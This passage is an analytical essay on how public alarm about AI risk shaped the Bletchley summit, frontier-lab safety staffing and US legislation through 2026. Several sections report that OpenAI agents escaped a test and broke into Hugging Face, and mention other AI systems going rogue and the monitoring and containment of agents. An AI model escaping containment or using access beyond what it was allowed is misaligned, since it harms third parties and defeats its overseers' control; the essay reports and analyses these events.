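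In ten weeks the government went from thinking it too early to regulate these models to calling the world together to discuss their dangers.

### Who proposed it?

Sunak gave his account in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the podcast Tools and Weapons. He said the three executives came to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that governments needed to prepare for the risks. The next day he told his staff, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a dedicated forum for world leaders, with the companies present because they, not governments, were developing the technology.

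Ritchie and colleagues give the executives a larger role, writing that all three argued for a British-led summit on AI governance when they met Sunak.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives almost the reverse of Sunak's account. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said it began with a polite discussion of economic opportunities, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by raising the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

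The dates are a problem for this account because the extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. Sunak could have heard about the statement early, since the organisers must have collected signatures before publishing it. But people recalling the meeting more than a year later could also have confused it with the following week's news. The reference to a summit already being planned could be hindsight too.

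Sunak's story also looks a little too neat. On the day of the meeting, Downing Street and the executives issued a joint statement, quoted by EM360Tech, that described the UK as "well-placed to lead the international discussion" on AI safety. Officials evidently wanted Britain to take a leading role before the night when Sunak says he thought of it, even if nobody had yet decided on a summit. Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, and his story makes both him and Anthropic's chief executive look good. The minutes of the meeting, or a dated note to the prime minister from the weeks before it, would be better evidence than all three accounts.

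Sunak's advisers may have contributed to the decision to hold a summit. Henry de Zoete, his adviser on AI, led Britain's work on the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and was already helping the government in the spring of 2023, according to another TIME article. Sunak later sent Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, around the world to prepare the summit. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, took over the taskforce in June. His appointment is good evidence that the government had become more worried about safety, but it came too late to have caused the decision to hold a summit.

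### Capability shock or warnings?

If Sunak decided on 25 May, the publication of the extinction statement cannot have prompted him, though it may still have helped him promote the summit. The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning of the previous week near the top. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote at the time that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. That was a natural inference from public information, but the private meeting took place before the statement was published.

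The summit would therefore probably have happened without the one-sentence statement. It is less clear that it would have happened without any organised warnings. The three competitors who went together to tell the prime minister about the dangers of their own products were engaged in catastrophic-risk advocacy, even if they were also lobbying and giving expert advice. They would hardly have had his attention without ChatGPT, but he would probably have been less alarmed if they had come only to talk about investment.

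The summit's subject also suggests that the warnings mattered. The Institute for Government reports that, in a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak mentioned chemical and biological weapons, fraud, child abuse and a superintelligence that could cause human extinction. He also told people not to be alarmed. ITPro Today contrasted his emphasis on doomsday scenarios with the White House's priorities. A government responding only to the chatbots people were using would probably have given more time to copyright and disinformation, as the G7 leaders did in May.

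Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between the effect of the whole surge and the effect of the organised warnings. Suppose a summit of governments on the dangers of advanced AI had a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2023, given everything that happened that spring. Suppose the chance would have been 15% with ChatGPT but no organised warnings, and 1% with neither. The probability that the surge was necessary for the summit is then 39/40, or about 98%, and the probability that the warnings were necessary is 25/40, or about 63%. The first figure would stay high under almost any reasonable assumptions. The second depends on how much ChatGPT alone would have alarmed Sunak, which is unknown.

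### Brexit and the wish for investment

Sunak had other reasons to want a summit. Britain had left the EU and needed a new role in technology policy, because it lacked America's companies and Europe's market. In the June press release, officials said leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely". They noted that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London. They also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain. Clifford wrote just before the summit that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment.

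These motives were real, but they predated 2023. Theresa May had promoted Britain to AI companies at Davos in January 2018, and Boris Johnson's government promised in a 2021 strategy to make the country "a global AI superpower". Neither prime minister held an AI summit, so these motives alone cannot explain why the government acted in 2023.

The surge of attention to AI risk was probably necessary for the summit, but Britain's ambitions better explain why it was held in Britain, at Bletchley Park. Many governments had seen ChatGPT and heard the warnings, but few had both a leading AI laboratory in their capital and such a strong need for a new international role. Focusing on safety also gave Britain a speciality, since the EU was already writing detailed rules and the United States had most of the companies. If Sunak had not acted, another government might have called a similar meeting in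 2024.

Winning votes was probably a minor motive for the AI summit. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged the summit a success but thought voters were unlikely to notice.

### What was new at Bletchley

A UN agency had held yearly "AI for Good" summits since 2017, so calling Bletchley the first global AI summit is an exaggeration. Bletchley was new in its focus on the most capable models and in who attended. Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all came, though Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only leader of a G7 country other than Britain to attend in person.

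Sunak chose to include China. He said that leaving it out would have been easier, and that he had discussed the question with Biden and his senior officials. He thought rules for AI would need China because it was the other superpower developing the technology. The Chinese delegation joined some sessions, while a smaller group of like-minded countries also met separately.

Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global AI risk. That is true only if the emphasis is on catastrophic risk, because the United States and China had both endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019 and both supported a call for responsible military AI at the Dutch conference in February 2023. Getting both countries to sign the same text on AI was an achievement, but it did not require the surge in attention to AI risk.

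The most practical result was an agreement that government institutes would test powerful models before release. Sunak had obtained the first promises of access from the three executives in May. According to TIME, officials then asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

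The institute grew out of the April taskforce, which came after ChatGPT but before the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement. The surge therefore affected it twice. ChatGPT probably led ministers to create and fund the taskforce, since they first wanted it to help Britain build and use such models. The later warnings help to explain why they turned it into a body that tests other people's models for danger.

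### From safety to action to impact

Participants at Bletchley agreed to hold more summits, and the name changed every time:

| Summit | Name | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | US, China and EU signed a declaration on severe risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and inclusion joined safety as themes; companies promised to write safety frameworks |
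| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | China signed the declaration; the US and Britain did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More attention to health, education and agriculture in poorer countries |

Each summit had a different host, so the changes in name and theme could reflect the hosts' priorities as well as how quickly governments stopped worrying about AI risk. France had a national AI champion to promote, and India wanted to represent countries that had been absent from most earlier talks. If Paris had hosted the first summit, that one might also have been about investment. Four meetings are too few to separate the effect of the host from the effect of time.

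Changes within a single country are better evidence of whether support for AI safety fell. In the United States, Vice President Kamala Harris, who attended the Bletchley summit, promised cooperation on safety, while her successor, JD Vance, warned the Paris summit that excessive regulation could hold AI back. Sunak said that the new administration saw safety as opposed to growth. Support did fall, but because of an election, so the change doesn't show that the people who had worried in 2023 had changed their minds.

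Britain's policy also changed, though less than the headlines suggested. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) describes a "sharp turn". Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This brought its work closer to the warnings of 2023, although *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the renaming as the end of the focus on safety. Britain said it had refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security.

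The Seoul summit is further evidence that a summit's name is a poor guide to its content. The title no longer included the word "safety", but the summit produced the most specific promises of the series. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI agreed to develop frameworks for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at a tolerable level. China's government, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the Seoul one.

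The summits' themes moved away from the fears that helped start the series, and Sunak said that Paris felt like a departure from Bletchley's agenda. But he was "relatively relaxed" about the themes varying, and thought the Indian summit was right to focus on benefits for poorer countries. At that summit, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he said that companies were still giving the British institute their models to test before release.

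The alarm of 2023 was probably needed to start the summits, but prestige and commercial interest may be enough to keep them going. Once the series existed, governments wanted to host it for reasons of their own, and leaders had a regular occasion to meet the heads of the AI companies. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was still working through the summits, as well as through the G7, the UN and the network of national institutes (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

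## Safety teams at the frontier AI companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already employed researchers to work on the dangers of AI when their executives warned Rishi Sunak about it in May 2023. The surge therefore can't explain why the companies have safety teams, but it might explain how large the teams became, what they work on and what the companies promised them.

### What existed before ChatGPT

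In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI from human feedback. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip they preferred. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until the model scored its movements highly. After about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which matters for safety because a formula can leave out something people care about, and an AI system may then exploit the gap.

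Both labs soon had longer-term plans. AI Watch, a database of people who work on AI safety, lists debate as a research plan from Paul Christiano at OpenAI, and recursive reward modelling as one from Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others at DeepMind. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other, which may help a person judge an answer they would struggle to check alone. In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI system's work with help from simpler systems they have already trained.

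Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Their departure reduced the number of safety researchers at OpenAI without necessarily changing the number in the field.

OpenAI later used human feedback to train its language models to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT, which would have been much less useful without that training. Safety researchers therefore helped create the product that set off the surge.

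### Counting the staff

None of the three companies publishes a regular count of its safety staff. The best figures from before ChatGPT are in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 survey. It counts only people working full time to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, not those working on problems such as bias or the safety of self-driving cars. Its estimates are based on staff pages, employees' answers, publication records and LinkedIn, and have very wide ranges.

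The broadest recent figures come from a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat points out that the column did not define safety. The count may include people who test models for flaws, stop customers from misusing products or write policy.

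The table adds figures from people at the companies and an outside estimate from 2025.

| Date | Who counts | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–21 | No usable count | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Technical researchers on existential risk | 20 (5–50) | 20 (5–60) | 15 (5–40) |
| 2022 | Governance and policy researchers on the same risk | 10 (1–20) | 10 (1–20) | – |
| Early 2023 | Scalable alignment team only | about 7 | – | – |
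| 2023–24 | Superalignment team only | about 20 | – | – |
| August 2024 | AGI alignment and frontier safety teams | – | 30–50 | – |
| September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| March 2026 | "Safety" staff, undefined | about 200 | about 170, with Anthropic | (see left) |

The count of safety researchers at OpenAI rose by 185 between September 2025 and March 2026. Most of that increase must come from the broader definition, since OpenAI almost certainly did not hire that many in that time.

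Older counts disagree nearly as much. The annual industry review State of AI (2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from under 100 the year before. But slides for the previous edition, State of AI (2021), give fewer than 50, and the survey's figures for the three companies in 2022 add up to 55. It is more likely that the reviewers changed whom they counted than that the number of safety researchers at large labs at least tripled in the year before ChatGPT.

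### Safety staff against total staff, revenue and the old trend

A safety team can grow quickly and still shrink as a share of its company. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, and the survey's middle estimates for technical and governance work add up to 30, or 8% of the staff. In March 2026 the company planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Olson's 200 would be just under 5% of the little over 4,000 employees it therefore had at the time.

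| OpenAI | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers on existential risk | 20 (2022) | 15 (2025) | down a quarter |
| Safety staff, broadest count available | 30 (2022) | 200 (2026) | about 7 times |
| All staff | 375 (January 2023) | just over 4,000 (March 2026) | about 11 times |
| Revenue | about $28 million (2022) | about $13 billion (2025) | over 400 times |

Based on revenue figures from press reports, OpenAI could have afforded far more safety researchers. But no kind of staff grew nearly as fast as revenue, so total staff is the fairer comparison.

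The share of OpenAI's staff working on safety probably fell between 2022 and March 2026, since the 2026 figure is lower even though its definition of safety staff is almost certainly broader. But the ranges for 2022 are so wide that the share that year could have been anything from 2% to 19%. To keep its March 2026 share, OpenAI would need nearly 400 safety staff by the time it reaches 8,000 employees.

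The same calculation can't be done for the other two companies. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, so the totals before and after are not comparable. EA Crux Project notes that DeepMind's safety research also has no separate budget line. For Anthropic, no available 2026 count separates its staff from Google DeepMind's.

The number of technical safety researchers in the whole field grew hardly faster after 2022 than before. The survey estimated that it had been growing by 28% a year since 2000, on the rough assumption that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. A separate estimate that the survey cites, of about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, implies 27% a year. The survey found 277 technical researchers in 2022, and a similar count in September 2025 found about 620, which is growth of 31% a year.

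Even 31% may be too high, because the 2025 list includes groups that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. But percentage growth usually slows as a field gets larger, so it might have slowed here without the surge. At the three companies alone, the estimates rose from 55 to 85, or about 16% a year, but the ranges are so wide that the true rate could easily be double that or close to zero.

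### Alarm, money or need

People attribute the growth of safety teams after 2023 to public alarm, investors' money or technical need. If public alarm was the main cause, companies should have hired mostly for work on catastrophic risks, starting in 2023, and slowed down when attention fell. If investors' money let companies expand every team, safety teams should have grown about as fast as the others. If companies needed safety staff because their models had become products, hiring should have followed product releases and failures, and the new staff should be working on models that people already use.

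OpenAI's figures fit the money explanation best. Its safety staff, broadly defined, grew along with the rest of the company, though probably more slowly. Alarm about extinction should have most increased the number of people working on extinction risk, but that number seems to have fallen.

However, the effects of money and ChatGPT are hard to separate, since investors put so much money into AI companies largely because of the chatbot's success. Their enthusiasm was not part of the surge of attention to AI risk, but without ChatGPT there would have been much less of both.

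There is better evidence that public alarm influenced the companies' written safety policies. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish these policies. Anthropic published its first policy tying precautions to its models' capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Such policies require tests that someone has to run, so the alarm of 2023 may have created safety jobs a year or two later, when newspapers were paying less attention.

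### Superalignment

OpenAI made the clearest promise of any company to its safety researchers in 2023, offering a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It announced the team on 5 July, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and shortly before the White House commitments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, would lead the team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

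The central idea predated the surge. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published a plan to train AI systems to do safety research. The surge may help explain the deadline, the computing power and the publicity. The surge added fewer people than the announcement might suggest, since Leike put the team at about 20 and some of them had probably moved from other teams at OpenAI.

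OpenAI's promise of computing power was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fixed amount, 20% of what the company had in July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), that amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

OpenAI did not keep even this promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

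OpenAI's dropped promise is good evidence that a public promise nobody can enforce can fail quickly, but weaker evidence that fading attention was the reason. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Altman, who was back in charge within days. After that, Sutskever's team would have been in a weak position regardless of public attention. Attention also had not disappeared when OpenAI dissolved the team. That same month, OpenAI joined other companies in Seoul in promising to write safety frameworks.

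OpenAI lost other safety staff besides the two leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from its governance team, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff focused on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to about 16. He was a critic of the company, but his figure is close to the outside estimate of 15 a year later.

### Google DeepMind's growth

Google DeepMind's main team for this kind of research says it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, so it almost doubled in twenty months. One member said the team could reasonably be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew its boundaries. Given that growth, it would have had 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, which is consistent with the survey's estimate of 20.

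How much of this growth needed a new cause after 2022? Suppose the team started with 20 people:

- Actual growth: 20 × 1.39 × 1.37, or about 38 people by August 2024
- The field's earlier trend of 28% a year: about 30 people by the same date

If the old trend had continued, the team would have added about 10 of the 18 extra people anyway. The other eight would be due to some combination of alarm, money and technical need. Nobody has published the team's own growth rate before 2023, and if it was only 20% a year, those three causes would account for about 11 people instead of eight.

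The timing gives little support to the idea that alarm caused the growth. The team grew almost as fast in under eight months of 2024 as in the whole of 2023, although recruiting takes time and some of the 2024 hires may have applied at the height of the surge. The figures do show that a company could expand this work without a dramatic public pledge, whereas OpenAI promised far more in 2023 and ended up with fewer people working on the same problem.

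The team's current work is the best evidence for technical need. Two of its members explain in Shah and Farquhar (2026), *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, that the team used to avoid the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because these seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works closely with the Gemini teams because it thinks today's models resemble the ones that could soon speed up AI research. It has helped build probes into Google's products to look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, and has worked with security staff to monitor the AI agents that Google uses internally.

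Hardly any of this work would have made sense in 2022, when there were few such agents to monitor. Some older research also continues. Most of the team members working on oversight are testing forms of debate, an idea OpenAI researchers proposed years before ChatGPT.

Shah and Farquhar do not give a headcount, and one would be harder to interpret now than in 2024. Their team did much of the work on the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, but a "huge number of teams across Google" now share the work. Counting only the original team would miss most of that growth, while counting everyone involved would include engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

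Money probably explains most of the growth in the companies' broader safety staff, and technical need explains much of what the newer staff do. Public alarm probably mattered more for the written policies and for OpenAI's promise of computing power. None of the available counts shows a jump in 2023 that only alarm could explain.

### Departures and dismissals in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company's safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The new reporting line does not change how many people check the models, though critics may reasonably worry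 that the researchers building a model will now overrule the people checking it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was spending more on safety in another way. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), it paused some frontier training in August and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. In July, it had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

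The overhead happens to equal the share that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team, but that promise was for research, while the new figure is for monitoring models as they work. The spending followed an accident, as would be expected if technical need drove it, but the accident also alarmed the public, and that alarm could have contributed to the spending. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety work at every stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release. Much of that work consists of software and computing power, which a count of safety staff doesn't include.

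OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the firings on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI publicly defended the decision, saying that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

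The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it accuses the three of mishandling, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

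Others left by choice. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit at about the same time and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had described similar resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew enormous attention, had worked on pretraining, so his exit should not be counted as a safety departure (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*).

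These departures are poor evidence about team size. The three people dismissed and Robinson, who resigned, were about 2% of the 200 people Olson counted at OpenAI. New recruits rarely make the news, unlike researchers who publish letters when they leave in protest. A team of 200 that lost 30 people in a year and hired 60 would generate alarming headlines all year and still grow by 15%. There is no public headcount from after the dismissals, so it is unclear whether the teams grew or shrank that autumn.

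The dismissals are better evidence of whether safety staff can do their jobs. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about their firing had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the company could hear fewer objections from its safety researchers even if it hired more of them.

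## Proposals that failed and the second surge of 2026

Governments adopted most of the policies traced so far. Studying only those, an error social scientists call selection on the outcome, makes public attention look more powerful than it is, because proposals that failed were often just as famous in 2023.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 AI proposals get heavy press coverage in one year and 10 of them pass, while another 10 get hardly any coverage and 2 of them pass. The pass rate is one in five in both groups, but someone who studies only the 12 successes will find that 10 of them, or 83%, had heavy coverage, and may conclude that the coverage got them through.

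The failure of a famous proposal shows that attention was not enough by itself, but attention may still have been necessary for the proposals that passed. Three well-known failures also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people remember them for their fame. They are more useful for finding out what the successes had that the failures lacked.

### Three failures of 2023 and 2024

The proposed six-month pause got about as much publicity as any AI proposal of 2023, but the labs could defeat it without a campaign by continuing their work. Each had a commercial reason to continue while its rivals did, as Hinton had expected. The pause letter's fallback was a government moratorium, but no American agency had clear power to stop a company from training a model.

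In the same week, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The authority was enforcing a European privacy law that had applied since 2018, and its complaints were about personal data and children's access, not extinction. Its legal powers let it interrupt an AI service at a time when a famous letter could not delay any training run.

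The second proposal to fail was a federal licensing agency. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for an agency that could grant or revoke permission to build the most powerful models. Gioino (2026), in *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations*, recounts that Senator Richard Blumenthal praised Altman warmly but the hearing led to "zero legislative text". Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley did publish an outline of a licensing scheme that September, but they did not turn it into a bill. Opposition was open but mild. IBM's witness at the same hearing wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI. A bigger obstacle was that Congress would have had to create both the agency and its powers.

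Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had the most ambitious plan. In June 2023 he announced nine closed-door forums at which technology executives and others would brief senators before Congress wrote a broad AI law. More than 60 senators came to the first, along with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sundar Pichai. Of the 108 people who had attended by the ninth, in December, 44 came from industry, more than from universities and civil society combined. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a roadmap, but according to Gioino, no bill followed.

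Nobody had drafted a law, so it is hard to say who opposed one. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the forums let billionaires shape the rules in their own favour, Senator John Thune called them inefficient, and advocacy groups saw the roadmap as proof of the big companies' influence. These critics wanted different things, and they had no draft on which to base a compromise and no existing AI statute to amend.

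### Was a vehicle waiting?

All three proposals lacked a vehicle, meaning an existing law, agency or bill that could carry them. The table compares them with some proposals that succeeded. Its ratings of attention and opposition are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Attention | Organised opposition | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Very high | Little needed | None | Labs ignored it |
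| Federal licensing agency, 2023 | High | Mild | None | No bill |
| Broad federal AI law | High | Scattered | None | A roadmap |
| Duty to report large training runs | High | Little before signing | Defense Production Act | Adopted |
| Tighter chip controls, 2023 | High | Chipmakers | The 2022 rule | Adopted |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | High | Strong | The draft AI Act | Adopted |
| US law funding AI research, 2020 | Low | Little | Annual defence bill | Adopted |
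| Bletchley summit | High | Little | None | Held |
| California's SB 53 | Moderate | Weaker than for SB 1047 | None | Adopted |

The research law of 2020 is a useful comparison because it passed without a surge of attention. Gioino contrasts it with two earlier bills that failed, one from 2017 to study AI and one from 2019 to require watermarks on synthetic media. Congress put the research law into a defence bill that it was going to pass anyway, and the law only funded research and training, which few legislators object to.

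The last two rows don't fit the pattern. Bletchley had no earlier series of AI safety summits to build on, but Rishi Sunak could call a meeting without a vote. Perhaps success depends on how few people have to agree. That would also explain Biden's order and the chip controls, though not the AI Act, which needed both the European Parliament and the member states. SB 53 is harder to explain, because California had no law on the safety of large models to amend. Counting the vetoed SB 1047 as its vehicle would make the term so broad that almost any success would have one.

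Another proposal failed even though it was attached to a bill that was very likely to pass. In 2025 Republican senators put their ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out.

Even where the pattern holds, the vehicle may not be the cause. Governments create laws and agencies for things that already have support, so having a vehicle is partly a sign of that support. Modest requests also fit into existing law more easily than drastic ones. A halt to AI training would have met fierce resistance in 2023 even if some agency could have ordered it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that proposals with a vehicle move first when attention is high.

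### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. The post had more than 100 million views within days. Coxon had been at the company for four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

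Gioino counts Coxon as at least the fifth insider in three years to give such a warning, after Hinton, Leike, Sutskever and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. None of the others affected Congress nearly as much. Gioino thinks Coxon's warning had more effect because Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed within hours and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

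Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, gives more weight to events. People had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July and about other AI systems that had gone rogue, and many had used AI agents themselves. If he is right, the second surge also had a capability shock behind it, though not a consumer product as new as ChatGPT. September 2026 is therefore not a clean example of warnings drawing attention without amazement at the technology. It does show that fear of extinction can dominate the news for a week without a product launch.

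Company leaders then revived the idea of slowing down. Altman said that OpenAI favoured a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, and Dario Amodei called for one among the leading labs in democratic countries, which he said might need an exemption from antitrust law. Neither man had signed the 2023 pause letter. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September, as Rozen reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, an accident, had already led OpenAI to pause some training in August, which was a small part of what the 2023 letter asked for.

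Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but their leaders did not. Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could police themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House had only four working days left before the November election.

Coxon deserves only some of the credit for the bills that lawmakers discussed that month. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says that his post got three senators, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, to support the same legislation. But Roll Call reports that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had already got through committee in the previous Congress. The House's FRONTIER Act was also older than the post. In August one of its supporters was seeking a September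 committee vote and new language on containing AI systems, because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

These two bills are also evidence against the idea that attention produces policy when a bill is already waiting. Both were ready or nearly ready when alarm peaked, and neither advanced. Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, with no committee action possible before the election. Having a bill ready evidently does not help much if the president and the Speaker oppose it.

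### The same interval in 2023

By 5 December 2026, 88 days had passed since Coxon's post. How much governments had done after 88 days in 2023 depends on where the count starts. If it starts with ChatGPT's release, it ends on 26 February 2023, when Washington had done very little in response, though one congressman had used ChatGPT to write a resolution about the chatbot. If it starts on 29 March, when the pause letter made the news, it ends on 25 June. The second comparison is fairer because both periods begin with a warning.

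| | 29 March to 25 June 2023 | 8 September to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company promises | None yet; the first seven companies signed in July | Six companies signed a White House accord |
| Regulators and courts | Italy's order against ChatGPT | US subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI; California's lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Congress | Altman's hearing; Schumer announced his forums | Three bills that would let officials block dangerous models |
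| International | G7 process began; Britain announced its summit | Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety |

The accord of 29 September came three weeks after Coxon's post, whereas the voluntary commitments of July 2023 came more than seven weeks after the extinction statement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it, and Amodei said it was only a start.

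Coxon's resignation did less to cause the investigations and lawsuits than their dates suggest. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but it had begun its consumer protection inquiry that summer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack explains the suit better than the resignation does. Neither the commission nor the state needed a new law, which fits the pattern of governments using existing powers first.

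The midterm elections would have taken place on 3 November regardless of AI. Democrats won both houses, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, but concern about electricity bills is at least as likely a reason as fear of extinction. The election may do a great deal for AI policy without being a result of the surge.

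Congress had much more on paper by December 2026 than it had after 88 days in 2023. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This is close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023.
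- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast they let AI improve itself. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

None of them had become law, but it is too early to conclude that the second surge achieved less than the first. Biden signed his executive order 215 days after the pause letter made the news, and 215 days after Coxon's post is 11 April 2027.

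### Why two surges are hard to compare

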